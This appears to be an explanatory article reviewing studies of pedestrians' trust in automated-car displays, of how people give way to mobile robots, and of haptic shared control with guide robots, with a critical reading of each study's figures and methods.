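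Displays on automated cars seem to get people across the road sooner. In *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022), 18 people in Ulm crossed a simulated road in virtual reality. They took 17.9 seconds on average, including the wait, when the cars had a display and 20.6 seconds when the cars had none. The researchers had explained the signals to them beforehand.

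### Reporting a stop and advising a crossing

An automated vehicle's display can report what the vehicle is doing ("stopping") or advise the pedestrian ("cross"). A pedestrian who relies on "stopping" leaves the vehicle to judge only whether it will stop. She still has to judge whether a cyclist is coming, whether the far lane is clear and whether she can get across in time. If she relies on "cross", she leaves those judgements to the vehicle too.

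The vehicle's software controls the brakes, so it can report a stop more reliably than it can judge whether crossing is safe. Suppose a car stops 99.99 percent of the times its display reads "stopping", but other traffic makes crossing dangerous at one in every hundred of those stops. A display reading "cross" would then be right only about 99 percent of the time, unless the software also checked the other traffic. That falls short of the earlier worked example, in which a robot's "go" had to be right more than 99.95 percent of the time to override the "wait" of a pedestrian who was right 95 percent of the time.

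An accurate report that a vehicle is stopping can also mislead pedestrians. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a vehicle might light its display because it is stopping for another pedestrian, or for something further down the road. Somebody who assumes the light is meant for her is treating that report as advice to cross.

The same lamps can mean that the car is yielding or that the pedestrian may cross, depending on what people have learnt about them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues told participants that a lit band meant the car was yielding. In Ulm, a blinking turquoise strip meant that the pedestrian could cross. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, used a green walking figure and a yellow hand, symbols borrowed from American traffic lights. Pedestrians may read too much into the green figure on a car's grille, where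 it applies only to that car, because at a traffic light it normally means that drivers on the road they are crossing have a red light.

Some designers would add a countdown to show how long a stationary vehicle will remain stopped. Colley and colleagues tested whether a five-second countdown on the bonnet would tempt people to dash across. It made no significant difference to participants' timing, but they had no appointment to keep and so had little reason to hurry.

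### A light that came on while the car kept going

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested how pedestrians respond when a car's display is wrong. They put 60 people aged 18 to 35 in a simulator at the University of Leeds, where they could walk around a projected street in a room nine metres by four. Each person faced 50 approaching cars, one at a time, on a single-lane road. Each car came round a blind corner at 30 miles per hour and either stopped or drove on. A bright white band around the roof and grille pulsed on three-quarters of the cars that stopped, and stayed dark on all those that drove on.

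By the 37th trial, participants had seen the light 18 times, not counting practice, and it had been right every time. On that trial the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car did not slow down. The same thing happened on the 50th trial.

The researchers divided participants into an early group, for whom the light normally came on one second before the car began to brake, and a late group, for whom it came on one second after. They excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that were not stopping, which left 53.

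| Trials in which the car drove on | Early group: on the road as it passed | Late group: on the road as it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Light off, 12 trials each before the first failure | 3 of 336 | 1 of 300 |
| Light on, first failure | 10 of 28 | 9 of 25 |
| Light on, second failure | 0 of 28 | 5 of 25 |

The trials with the light off provide a baseline, which street observations usually lack. When the same car drove on at the same speed without a light, participants were on the road in fewer than 1 percent of trials. At the first failure the figure was 36 percent, so the light accounts for nearly all of that 36 percent.

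Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe how almost everyone walked to the edge of the road and stopped, and some set off as soon as the light came on. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 38 metres in just under three seconds, about as long as an adult takes to walk across a 4.2-metre lane. Anyone who set off at once at a normal pace was therefore still in the lane when the car arrived. Some people noticed in time and stepped back, but the simulated car hit others.

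The researchers think the 19 people on the road at the first failure relied on the light and initially ignored the car's movement. If so, most of them had not formed a contrary judgement, so they were relying on the light but not deferring to it.

Eighteen correct signals were weak grounds for such reliance. A display that failed 15 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 18 trials. To rule out a failure rate above one in 20,000 with the same confidence, a pedestrian would have to see about 60,000 correct signals in a row. Pedestrians cannot see that many on their own crossings, so they have to rely on someone else's assurance that a display is reliable. The participants in Leeds had such an assurance in their consent form, which stated that a lit display meant the car was yielding. They also knew that no car could hurt them, so the 36 percent figure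 should not be read as a forecast for real streets.

The early and late groups did equally badly at the first failure, but all five people on the road at the second failure came from the late group (p = 0.019). Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the false light to mislead the early group more. They suggest that an early light leaves people time to check whether the car is slowing, and that the early group learned from the first failure to use that time.

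The car's distance when the light came on is another possible explanation. Given the car's speed and braking, the late group normally saw the light come on with the car about 21 to 31 metres away, and the early group with it about 46 to 56 metres away. A false light at 38 metres gave the late group more room than they were used to and the early group less. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and five people are too few to support a firm conclusion about timing.

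### Trust after a false signal

Participants in Leeds rated their trust at about 2 out of 10 right after a failure, but trust recovered almost immediately when the light worked again. They remained a little more careful, and both groups stepped out later than they had before the first failure.

Holländer and colleagues found a similar recovery with their green figure and yellow hand. Each of their 18 participants, aged 18 to 80, encountered an automated car 12 times in virtual reality, and nine of them saw one false signal, in the ninth encounter. The nine participants' trust and sense of safety fell sharply but soon returned. However, the false signal alternated between a green figure on a car that drove on and a yellow hand on a car that stopped, so only four or five people saw the dangerous kind. The car hit nobody, and some people waited needlessly when it was stopping for them.

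A display that has failed once in 19 signals has a terrible record for road crossing, because a wrong "go" can kill someone. Being right 95 percent of the time is therefore a weak reason for trust to recover quickly.

Repeated failures have a clearer effect. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 36 people videos of a car approaching across a car park at 15 kilometres per hour, with light signals added to its windscreen. Ratings of the display improved while it matched the car's movement and fell significantly after repeated mismatches. The 17 participants aged 65 or over rated it more favourably throughout than the 19 younger ones. Misplaced trust could be more dangerous for older pedestrians because they are more likely to be severely injured in accidents. However, these participants were sitting at a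 screen and did not have to cross. Children may rely on displays even more. Colley and colleagues cite work by Deb and colleagues in which children relied on them entirely.

### Walking out despite the signal

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct warning. Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023), in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, surveyed 731 people online about three interfaces: bands of lights on the vehicle, a virtual driver on its windscreen, and connected posts along the road. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of a stopped car while a second car overtakes it, and the interface flashes a danger signal. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, whether the signal would make them want to cross. The averages were 3.35 for the virtual driver, 3.46 for the lights and 3.49 for the posts. Bonneviot and colleagues conclude that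 people would, on average, cross despite the warning, and take this as a sign of overtrust.

The answers do not support that conclusion. All three averages fall slightly on the side of not wanting to cross, relative to the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The statement also came in a list of compliments, such as that the warning was useful and appealing, so some people may have answered it as another rating of the device. The same participants averaged about 4.6 on the statement that the warning would help them understand whether to cross. On a plainer question, about whether they would cross in an ordinary situation even if the posts showed pedestrians a red light, they averaged 2.34.

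Colley and colleagues observed people's behaviour, although in an artificial situation. In one part of their study, every automated car signalled that it would not stop. The cars travelled at 50 kilometres per hour, at most 40 metres apart, which left gaps of under three seconds. The researchers told participants that the cars had emergency brakes and that it was random whether a car stopped. Each of the 18 participants crossed three times, and in all 54 runs a car had to brake hard. Four runs ended in a collision. The average time on the pavement fell from 25.1 seconds in the first run to 17.9 in the third.

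But the stream of cars never ended, so nobody could reach the other side by waiting. Afterwards, eleven participants said they would wait in real life, and five said they would still cross.

A pedestrian who walks out in front of an automated car, relying on it to brake, is overriding its decision to keep going rather than deferring to it. She may trust the vehicle a great deal while ignoring its signal.

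Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, use a simple calculation to explain why this might pay. Suppose that crossing without a collision is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth −1 and being hit is worth −1,000. If the car will yield with probability p, crossing is better than waiting when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1,000) > −1

which requires p to be above 0.998, or odds of about 500 to 1. A pedestrian can seldom be that sure of a human driver. If she believes that an automated car will always stop, p is 1, and on these values she should always walk out.

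Şahin and colleagues had 36 people, with an average age of 25, play a virtual-reality game in which they delivered pizzas across a one-way road. Cars came in two waves, about three seconds apart. Players could jaywalk in front of the second wave or wait for it to pass, and in some rounds only jaywalking was quick enough to earn a bonus. The researchers told players that automated cars always yielded and that human drivers might not.

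The estimated probability of crossing was 73 percent when the first car of the second wave was automated and 26 percent when a human was driving it. Players were also more likely to cross under time pressure, with 49 percent crossing in urgent rounds and 35 percent in others. In some rounds, players could get a human driver to stop with a gesture. When the researchers analysed only the 524 of 860 decisions in which they considered the crash risk equal, the probabilities were almost the same, at 71 percent for automated cars and 72 percent for human-driven ones.

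Şahin and colleagues conclude that people were responding to the risk of a crash and not to automation as such. That is plausible, but the second analysis leaves out cases where players stepped in front of a human-driven car before they could know whether it would stop. Because this selects decisions partly by what the players did, the remaining decisions may not be comparable. The result also depends on the players believing that automated cars always stop, which the instructions told them. The experiment suggests how people might behave if they were convinced of this, but it cannot show how many pedestrians are.

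### When other pedestrians cross first

In another part of the Ulm study, three simulated pedestrians walked into the road even though the first automated car was not going to stop. Participants spent an average of 9.2 seconds on the pavement with this group present and 14.6 seconds without it. Colley and colleagues found no evidence that a display changed the group's effect on crossing times, but with 18 participants they could have missed any difference that wasn't large.

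The effect was bigger in the pizza game, where players crossed with an estimated probability of 38 percent when they were alone and 74 percent when a simulated person walked out beside them. A police officer reduced the probability to 16 percent. A mother and child who waited barely changed it, at 39 percent. Rosenbloom's observations at a real crossing, by contrast, suggested that people are less likely to cross on red when others are waiting. The game may have removed much of the normative influence found on a street, because players were earning points in front of characters who could not disapprove of them.

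Neither experiment isolates the effect of copying, because the simulated pedestrians also changed the traffic. The person in the game made the oncoming cars stop, and in Ulm the cars in the far lane stopped when the group was on the road. Participants who followed could have crossed because they saw that it had become safer.

A virtual-reality study from Queensland looked at whether other people affect how pedestrians learn to use displays. According to a press release from QUT, the researchers' university, participants complied with the displays more when they saw others respond appropriately. They also imitated people who responded wrongly, and then found the displays harder to understand and trusted them less. These effects disappeared once participants were familiar with the displays. The press release gives no crossing rates, so the size of the influence is unclear.

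This looks like informational influence, since people stopped needing others' example once they knew what the signals meant. If it works the same way on a street, the danger will be greatest when vehicles with displays first arrive in a city, because few people will understand the lights and a pedestrian who misreads them could lead others into the road.

### Trials with real vehicles

Pedestrians already meet commercial driverless taxis at zebra crossings without traffic lights, where no researcher has told them what a display means. Some may not notice the display. People in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' pilot tests sometimes missed the original light band, so the researchers made it brighter before measuring how often it misled people. The simulator results may therefore overestimate how many people a false light would mislead at a first encounter. But the risk could grow with experience.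 Colley and colleagues cite a longitudinal study by Stefanie Faas and colleagues in which people came to trust automated vehicles more and started to cross sooner over time.

There is still little evidence from real vehicles. A Gazeta, a Brazilian news outlet, describes a British trial in which University of Nottingham researchers disguised a driver so that the car looked empty. They reported high trust among pedestrians, but A Gazeta gives no figures for trust or crossing.

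The most recent trials used an automated shuttle on a campus in Chemnitz in July and August 2026. According to idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), researchers from Chemnitz and Berlin varied the shuttle's speed and presented it as automated, driven by a person on board or driven remotely. Participants generally rated the encounters as safe and comfortable. Their ratings did not differ significantly according to who or what was said to be driving, but higher speeds slightly reduced perceived safety and comfort. In a separate study, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped substantially affected the ratings.

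These preliminary results are about how people felt and what they intended to do, and the announcement does not give the number of participants, so the driving mode could still have a small effect. The results agree with the studies in which pedestrians relied mainly on a vehicle's movement. Braking also has an advantage over a light as a signal, because a car that is slowing down gives the pedestrian more time even if she is wrong to think it will stop, whereas a light can come on while the car keeps its speed.

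## Giving way when a person and a robot meet

On a pavement or in a station, there is usually no signal to show whether a person or a robot should go first. They settle it by how they move, often within a second or two. People often let the robot pass, but their reasons may have nothing to do with its judgement.

### How two walkers settle who goes first

Two people on crossing paths can tell who will reach the crossing point first before they get there. *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which the order was predictable with 95 percent confidence 2.5 metres before the crossing. The walker who is ahead speeds up slightly and veers away, while the other makes the larger adjustment by slowing down and steering to pass behind. Walkers normally keep the original order because swapping would take more effort.

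*Collision avoidance between two walkers* describes such an encounter as joint control of the minimum predicted distance, which is how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction. For two walkers at right angles with the same speed v, one of whom would reach the crossing point Δ seconds before the other, it is

d = v × Δ / √2

At 1.4 metres per second, a lead of 0.3 seconds gives a distance of about 0.3 metres. Vassallo and colleagues made this distance positive when the person would arrive first and negative when the robot would. A change from positive to negative means the person has given up her lead.

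In narrow places, there may be no room to steer behind somebody. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) describes 54 pairs of laboratory staff who passed each other in a mock shop, one playing a clerk and the other a customer. Some stepped aside and turned their bodies to slide past, while in other pairs one person stopped to let the other pass.

### A robot that could not react

In Vassallo and colleagues' experiment, seven people walked across a gymnasium through a gap in a high wall. Beyond the gap, a wheeled robot 1.42 metres tall crossed their path in a straight line at a constant 1.4 metres per second. The researchers timed its start from each person's walking speed, so that the person and the robot were due to reach the crossing point within 0.6 seconds of each other. The robot could not react to anyone. Participants knew only that a moving obstacle might get in their way.

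In 70 of 243 trials (29 percent), the participant was on course to pass first but gave way. No participant who was on course to pass second went first. At their closest, the person and the robot were on average 0.83 metres apart, measured from the middle of the person's shoulders to the centre of the robot's base, which leaves perhaps 40 centimetres of clear space.

The 29 percent figure understates how readily people gave way, because in 69 of the trials they had no lead to give up. They were ahead in the other 174 trials and gave up the lead in 40 percent of them. In 63 of those 174, they were so far ahead that they hardly had to adjust. Excluding these trials, they gave up the lead 63 percent of the time.

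When people gave way despite being set to pass first, their median lead was only 0.29 metres between centres, so the robot would probably have hit them if they had changed nothing. They could have hurried to pass safely in front. Two pedestrians in similar conditions pass about 0.81 metres apart, and the typical participant needed to gain only about half a metre to pass that far ahead of the robot, but instead gave up nearly 0.9 metres to pass behind it.

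Vassallo and colleagues suggest that passing in front felt more dangerous. Participants did not know where the robot was going or how it was controlled, had no experience of whether such robots cooperate, and could see that it was heavy enough to hurt their legs. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. It also had no trials with a person in the robot's place, so the contrast with how people treat each other relies on earlier studies.

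### Three reasons for stepping aside

People who step aside for a robot are deferring to it if they accept its judgement that it should go first and would otherwise have gone first themselves. They may instead be avoiding a collision with a machine that might not stop, or being polite to the robot or to whoever is waiting for its delivery.

An experimenter could separate these reasons by changing what people know about a robot and counting how often they give way.

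| What people learn beforehand | If they accept its judgement | If they fear a collision | If they are polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot always stops for people | Little change | They give way less | Little change |
| The robot often goes at the wrong moment | They give way less | They give way as much or more | Little change |
| The robot is empty and nobody is waiting for it | Little change | Little change | They give way less |

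A trolley pulled along a rail at the robot's speed would be a useful comparison, because people wouldn't credit it with judgement or feel rude for cutting in front of it. Earlier researchers moved a mannequin along a rail, but their participants either had to give way or met it head-on, so they couldn't choose who crossed first.

Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2018), in *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, ran a test similar to the one in the table's first row. They programmed the same robot to follow human rules. Two metres before the crossing point, it steered behind a person who was ahead and in front of one who was not. Ten people completed 279 trials. They gave up their lead in 22 of the 166 trials in which they were ahead, or 13 percent, compared with 40 percent when the robot could not react.

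The robot looked the same in both experiments, so its appearance cannot explain the drop. Fear of a collision can explain it, because people had less reason to worry about a robot that moved out of their way. But the robot's detour also increased the participant's lead, so some people who would have given way may not have needed to decide whether to. The researchers had also told participants this time that the robot could adapt to them, and that expectation, the detour or both could have caused the drop.

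### Right of way at a doorway

In *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, Thomas (2019) asked people whether they deferred to a robot's judgement. Twenty participants at Simon Fraser University in Canada walked through a doorway while a robot carrying a cargo box came the other way. In each trial, they met the robot once when they were nearer the door and once when the robot was nearer. If its path was blocked, the robot backed up half a step and waited two seconds if it had right of way, or eight if it did not, before trying to advance. It stopped if anyone came too close.

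When the robot was nearer the door, five participants never let it go first and six always did. The other nine changed their behaviour in the last trial, after the experimenter had explained the robot's rules. Five of them stopped giving way and four started. An average across participants would show almost none of these differences. The explanation could encourage either response, since it told participants both that the robot would back down and that it had a reason for going first. The experimenter had also told everyone to give the robot priority in the trial just before, which may have affected their behaviour in the last one.

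When asked why they would let the robot go first, ten people said it had right of way, five cited safety, four cited curiosity, and one said they would never let it go first. Some people therefore accept that a robot can be entitled to go first, but they are not necessarily deferring to its judgement. The robot was nearer the door and would have had right of way by ordinary custom, so many of those ten probably agreed that it should go first. The safety answers are also ambiguous, because some of these people were worried about damaging the robot.

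Participants were no more likely to respect the robot's right of way when they knew the experimenter was driving it, so politeness towards a human operator seems to have mattered little. However, a modest difference could easily not show up in a study of 20 people.

In a second study, *Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction*, Vaughan and Thomas (2019) made the robot more assertive and communicative. It estimated early who would have right of way, then promptly made room or pressed ahead. Thomas reports that this polarised participants.

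### Whether people put themselves first

Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, argue that people see robots as servants and therefore usually put themselves first when they come into conflict with one. They asked 86 people online about 11 imagined conflicts. The likelihood that people said they would give the machine priority averaged from 29 percent, for an empty automated car looking for a parking space, to 83 percent, for a robot already ahead in a food queue.

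Participants were 20 percentage points more likely to give way when the car was full of people. For a telepresence robot, which lets a distant person see and speak through it, the likelihood rose by 14 points when a user was connected. In both cases, participants also saw the machine more strongly as representing a human and rated its social status about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale. Babel and colleagues conclude that people overlook the human an empty machine is serving, such as a passenger the car is going to collect.

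The survey shows that people see a machine as having higher status the more it seems to represent a human. It cannot show that status makes people give way, because the outcome also affects any passengers. One man would have taken the parking space unless the car was carrying elderly or disabled people. Everyone also read about the empty car and the unconnected robot before the versions with people, which made the researchers' purpose easier to guess.

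The claim that people put themselves first rests mainly on earlier studies. In some of them, people were less willing to help a robot when they had a competing task. Babel and colleagues' own results are more mixed. One man wrote, "The robot can wait. I am a human", but others applied "first come, first served" to robots. The averages for the food queue and for robots that needed to clean were all above 50 percent.

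These answers do not contradict the gymnasium results, because a person may think a robot deserves no priority and still get out of its way. Someone answering a survey about a parking space runs no risk of a collision, but a walker in front of a moving robot does, and letting it pass takes her perhaps a second.

### Robots among pedestrians

Cheon and Shin watched people in Seoul consistently make room for delivery robots, and fear of a collision only partly explains why. In the more crowded district, people often noticed a robot late and swerved at the last moment, which looks like collision avoidance. But people also patted the robots and fiddled with their antennas, and construction workers remarked that the food would spoil at that speed. The robots frequently paused for pedestrians and bicycles, and stepping aside was often the easiest way to end a stand-off. The robots used their horns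 and recorded voices only on people, not on dogs, boxes or other robots.

For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth recorded six hours of video of two kinds of cleaning robot at a large European airport. In one clip, a robot stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child. They stopped too, unsure whether it was letting them pass. After a few seconds they began to walk round it, and the robot set off into the mother's new path. She had to pull her child along to get past.

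People cannot tell whether a stationary robot is yielding or stuck, which Brown and colleagues call the halting problem. In another clip, a robot headed for a gap in a café queue. The people in the queue moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled and eventually went round, and one of them had to move again. They had accommodated what they took to be the robot's choice, although it made no sense to them. The researchers chose clips that showed such problems clearly, and the robots often moved about without trouble, so the videos cannot show how common the problems are.

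Larger datasets show little about why people give way. Zug, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *Using Unsupervised Learning to Explore Robot-Pedestrian Interactions in Urban Environments*, identified 987 encounters between pedestrians and a robot with a cargo box in Freiberg, Germany. A person was driving the robot, and the analysis covered speeds, angles and distances, but not who gave way. Zug and colleagues also describe a study by Gehrke and colleagues, who filmed 201 encounters with delivery robots. Gehrke's team measured the time between one party leaving the possible collision point and the other reaching it. If researchers also recorded who was set to pass first, they could test whether the gymnasium result holds on a street. If people give way because they fear a collision, they should give up short leads more often than long ones, and seldom give way to a robot that has clearly stopped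 for them.

### Robots that always stop and robots that never do

Many designers assume that a robot should give way. Under *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), a robot should stop completely for a person crossing its path, and wait outside a narrow doorway if the person gets there first. People may expect this too. In *Be a Robot!*, participants who steered a robot across somebody's path preferred to drive straight and stop if a collision was possible.

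People have little reason to wait for a robot that always stops. In the earlier calculation for cars, being hit was 1,000 times as bad as waiting, so a pedestrian had to be 99.8 percent sure that the car would yield before going first. If a bump from a slow delivery robot is only 20 times as bad as waiting, about 90 percent is enough, and regular passers-by could soon be that confident.

On a crowded pavement, such a robot could be stuck for a long time. Suppose that people pass at random at an average rate of λ per second, that none of them gives way, and that the robot needs a gap of T seconds. Its average wait is

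(e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ

If people pass at random, a robot that waits for a six-second gap will wait about 32 seconds on average when 30 people pass per minute, and more than six minutes when 60 do. Operators therefore have a reason to make their robots more assertive.

Almost everyone would yield to a robot that never stopped, but they would do so because they expected it to hit them if they didn't, which is the opposite of trusting it to serve their interests. The robot would also be dangerous to anyone who did not notice it or could not move in time, such as a commuter on the phone or a blind pedestrian.

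Evidence is mixed on whether people exploit a robot that stops. Players in the pizza game were far more likely to step in front of cars they had been told would always yield. Of Thomas's 20 participants, five stopped giving way after learning the robot's rules, but ten still let it go first. *AToM* (2025) describes ten people who each met an adapting robot at a doorway 20 times. One always went first after the fifth round, while another began to give way after the fifteenth. These are selected examples, but they show that people can settle into opposite habits with the same robot.

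It is less clear whether people learn to give way to a robot that never stops. The gymnasium participants gave way to one, but Vassallo and colleagues did not measure trust or report whether participants gave way more as the trials went on.

A robot can give way or go first depending on who is ahead, as the one in the 2018 experiment did. In the 113 trials where it was set to go first, participants took the lead from it only three times. They had nothing to gain by pushing in, so pedestrians in a hurry might be less obliging. On a street, the robot would also have to stop for anyone who failed to move, and make it clear whether it was waiting or about to set off. If people came to rely on it to do both, fear of a collision would no longer explain why someone who had arrived first let it pass.

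## Being guided by a robot through touch

Someone who meets a delivery robot can watch what it does before deciding how to respond, but someone holding a guide robot's handle has less chance to do so. If the robot turns left while she walks straight on, each pulls on the other through the handle. Because of this physical coupling, neither can move far without moving the other, so movement settles their disagreements, often before she could put them into words.

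*Holding hands may be more effective in group decision making*, from the Paris robotics institute ISIR, distinguishes touch, the sense of texture and temperature, from kinaesthesia, the sense of effort. A handler relies mainly on kinaesthesia to tell what her robot is doing. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* gives the example of two people carrying a large object. They have little to negotiate if both know where the exit is, but in an unfamiliar building they must agree on the way as they go. Similarly, a handler and her robot may have the same destination but differ about when to cross the road.

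### A left-or-right choice through a handle

*Implementation of haptic communication in comanipulative tasks* (Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2016) reduced such disagreements to a choice between left and right. Two people, separated by an opaque screen and wearing headphones, each put a finger on their own small handle, which moved only sideways. A cursor showed the average position of the two handles, and the pair had to keep it on a path that scrolled down their monitors. At intervals, the path ran straight for a second and then forked.

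Each person's monitor could highlight one branch of the fork. Sometimes both people saw the same branch highlighted, sometimes they saw opposite ones, and sometimes only one person saw a highlight. They could not talk, so they had to choose a branch together through the handles and the cursor.

Roche and Saint-Bauzel used data from seven pairs to look for early signs of which branch a pair would take. The average force on the handles during the first 0.9 seconds predicted the choice 83 percent of the time, and the cursor's position at that point predicted it 87 percent of the time. The best predictor was initiative, measured as the first movement of either handle 30 percent of the way towards a branch. The pair took that branch 94 percent of the time.

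The 94 percent figure overstates how decisive initiative was. On average, the handle reached the 30 percent mark only 0.2 seconds before the movement ended, so the measure partly predicts a movement from its own beginning. Neither branch was wrong, and people lost nothing by giving up their assigned preference, so the experiment tested coordination more than deference.

### How a push conveys confidence

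In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) gave pairs of people a task with a right answer. Each person saw two images, one after the other, and decided alone which contained an odd item, moving a handle left or right to answer. If the two disagreed, the researchers linked their handles and the pair had to answer together. The researchers therefore recorded each person's own judgement before she felt her partner's force, as they should in a test of deference.

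The 17 pairs in the analysis disagreed in 850 of 2,176 trials. The researchers excluded another pair because one member always went along with her partner, although hers may be the clearest case of deference in the experiment.

The pair chose the side preferred by whoever moved first 66.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Once a handle had moved 5 percent of the way to one side, the pair chose that side 88.5 percent of the time. The second figure may be higher than the first because the handles were linked, so the two people could already have been pushing against each other before either handle moved that far.

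Those who got their way also pushed harder, with an average peak force of 0.75 newtons, compared with 0.43 for their partners. These are light forces, roughly the weights of 75 and 45 grams. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that early, forceful movements convey confidence, since people generally respond faster when they are surer of an answer.

They argue that pairs did not simply follow whoever moved first or pulled harder, because joint decisions took 2.9 seconds on average and individual ones took 0.9. But decisions would also take longer if the two people were just pulling against each other. The pairs' accuracy is better evidence. Evenly matched pairs were more accurate than their better member, which should not have happened if the pushes had carried no information about who was right.

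The researchers explain this with a model in which each person contributes her confidence, meaning how large a difference she perceived relative to her own usual error. If k is the weaker member's sensitivity divided by the stronger member's, the model predicts

pair's sensitivity / stronger member's sensitivity = (1 + k) / √2

Two equally good judges should therefore be about 41 percent more sensitive together than either is alone. If one is a fifth as sensitive as the other, the pair should be about 15 percent less sensitive than its better member. The pair breaks even with its better member when the weaker one is about 41 percent as sensitive (k = 0.41). Below that, the weaker member adds as much random error as the stronger one but too little information to make up for it.

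The results fit the model. The 13 evenly matched pairs did better than their better members, and the 4 unequal pairs did worse, although four pairs is a very small sample. A guide robot with good sensors and a handler who can barely hear the traffic would also be an unequal pair. If the model applied to them, deciding each crossing by pushing against each other could be worse than leaving the decision to whichever of them judged that crossing better.

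Touch was also quick, whereas pairs in an earlier study took 13.9 seconds to settle the same kind of disagreement by talking. However, this compares separate experiments. A handle can convey "left" or "not yet" but not easily the reason, and Pezzulo and colleagues expect speech to work better when the options are open-ended.

### A robot partner that leads or follows

People who move an object together often divide the work, with one controlling the early part of the movement and the other the late part. *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction (2007)* describes a robot programmed to control one of these parts. Participants believed they were working with another person, but they did not take on the other part as they would have with a real human partner.

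Roche and Saint-Bauzel instead built a virtual partner, software that moved the handle through a motor and could lead or follow at each fork. It calculated a smooth movement towards its own branch and drew a starting time at random from a distribution based on human starting times. If the person moved the cursor 30 percent of the way to one side before that time, the software followed, even towards the other branch. Otherwise it started moving and led, but it gave up the lead if the force between them exceeded 0.7 newtons for a fifth of a second.

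Fourteen people used the software, each believing their partner was the person behind the screen. They led in 66 percent of choices and the software in 34 percent. They also kept the cursor closer to the path with the software than with each other.

The software's 34 percent depends on the rules for giving way, so it is not a rate of deference. *An experimental study of parameters influencing physical Human-Robot negotiation* reports that changing the software's thresholds significantly changed how far people dominated it. A designer can therefore make users look more or less deferential by adjusting the thresholds.

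*A study of haptic communication in comanipulative decision-making tasks* found that roles divided similarly in human pairs and in pairs with a virtual partner, and that knowing whether the partner was human did not appear to affect performance. In Zonca and colleagues' length-estimating task, however, people gave more weight to a partner they thought was a robot. Perhaps people rely less on assumptions about robots when they can feel what their partner is doing, or the haptic experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

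A robot's push can mislead people who interpret it as they would a person's push. The virtual partner started later when it had no highlighted branch, but its starting time was otherwise random, so a quick start was not evidence of certainty. A guide robot with fast, strong motors might likewise seem confident when its sensors had detected very little.

### Why people may prefer a robot's guidance

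*For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot* (Ivanova, Carboni and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 44 adults followed a moving target by bending one wrist, while a motor pulled the wrist towards a partner's position. The partner was another participant, a program that followed the target exactly, or a robot that reacted to the participant's movements. The participants did not know which partner they had.

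Participants ranked the exact program first, the reactive robot second and the human last. The difference between the two robotic partners was not significant (p = 0.084), but both did significantly better than the human. Participants felt less in control with the exact program, but they used less energy with it and rated it the most predictable and helpful.

The exact program had an unfair advantage because it never made a mistake. The reactive robot offers a better comparison, since the researchers matched its skill to each participant's. People could not reliably tell it from a human but found it more predictable, which suggests that they liked its steadier movements rather than the idea of working with a robot. Participants relied on their partners but did not necessarily defer to them, because everyone was trying to follow the same target.

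A predictable guide may still be unreliable. For example, a robot that always stepped off the kerb three seconds after arriving would be predictable but dangerous.

People may also follow a machine because it is more active than they are. In *Follow the force* (Liu, Leib and Franklin, 2023), 11 people tilted a virtual board to roll a ball to a target. Each person controlled one end of the board, and software that reacted either strongly or weakly to the ball controlled the other. How much participants led depended on which software they had. Feeling the software's force through the handle improved coordination only when they were following, and it did not significantly shorten the time they took to finish.

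### The feeling of being in control

The sense of agency is a user's feeling that she controls an action and, through it, an effect in the world. It differs from perceived agency, which is her belief about what the robot can do. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes a leading theory in which people compare the result they expected from an action with the one they got, and their sense of agency weakens when the two noticeably differ.

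*Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020) tested how a robot's push affects people's sense of agency. The 22 participants moved a handle to whichever of three targets lit up. Depending on the block of trials, a motor pushed the handle towards the correct target, towards a wrong one, or not at all. The push lasted 0.3 seconds and peaked at 10 newtons, about the weight of a kilogram.

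| Push from the motor | Average self-rated agency, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Towards the correct target | 0.68 |
| Towards a wrong target | 0.56 |

Endo and colleagues found that people felt clearly less agency with a wrong push than with no push. They emphasise that people also felt more agency with a correct push than with a wrong one, even though people contributed slightly less of the force that moved the handle when the push was correct. However, this difference in agency was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ratings therefore suggest that good help reduces the sense of agency less than bad help does, but not that help increases it.

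Collier and colleagues varied how much of the control people shared. Their 24 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards an object, and the software blended their commands with its own:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot chooses the direction. As α rose, the arm took a shorter path but users felt less in control, even though the robot was heading for the object they wanted. The joystick did not push back, so the user and robot shared control without being physically coupled.

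Collier and colleagues propose the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement as a rough measure of lost agency. If the user's and robot's commands are equally strong, 60 degrees apart and given equal weight (α = 0.5), the arm moves 30 degrees away from the direction the user chose. A handler might similarly feel less in control if a guide robot took a different path to the kerb she was already heading for.

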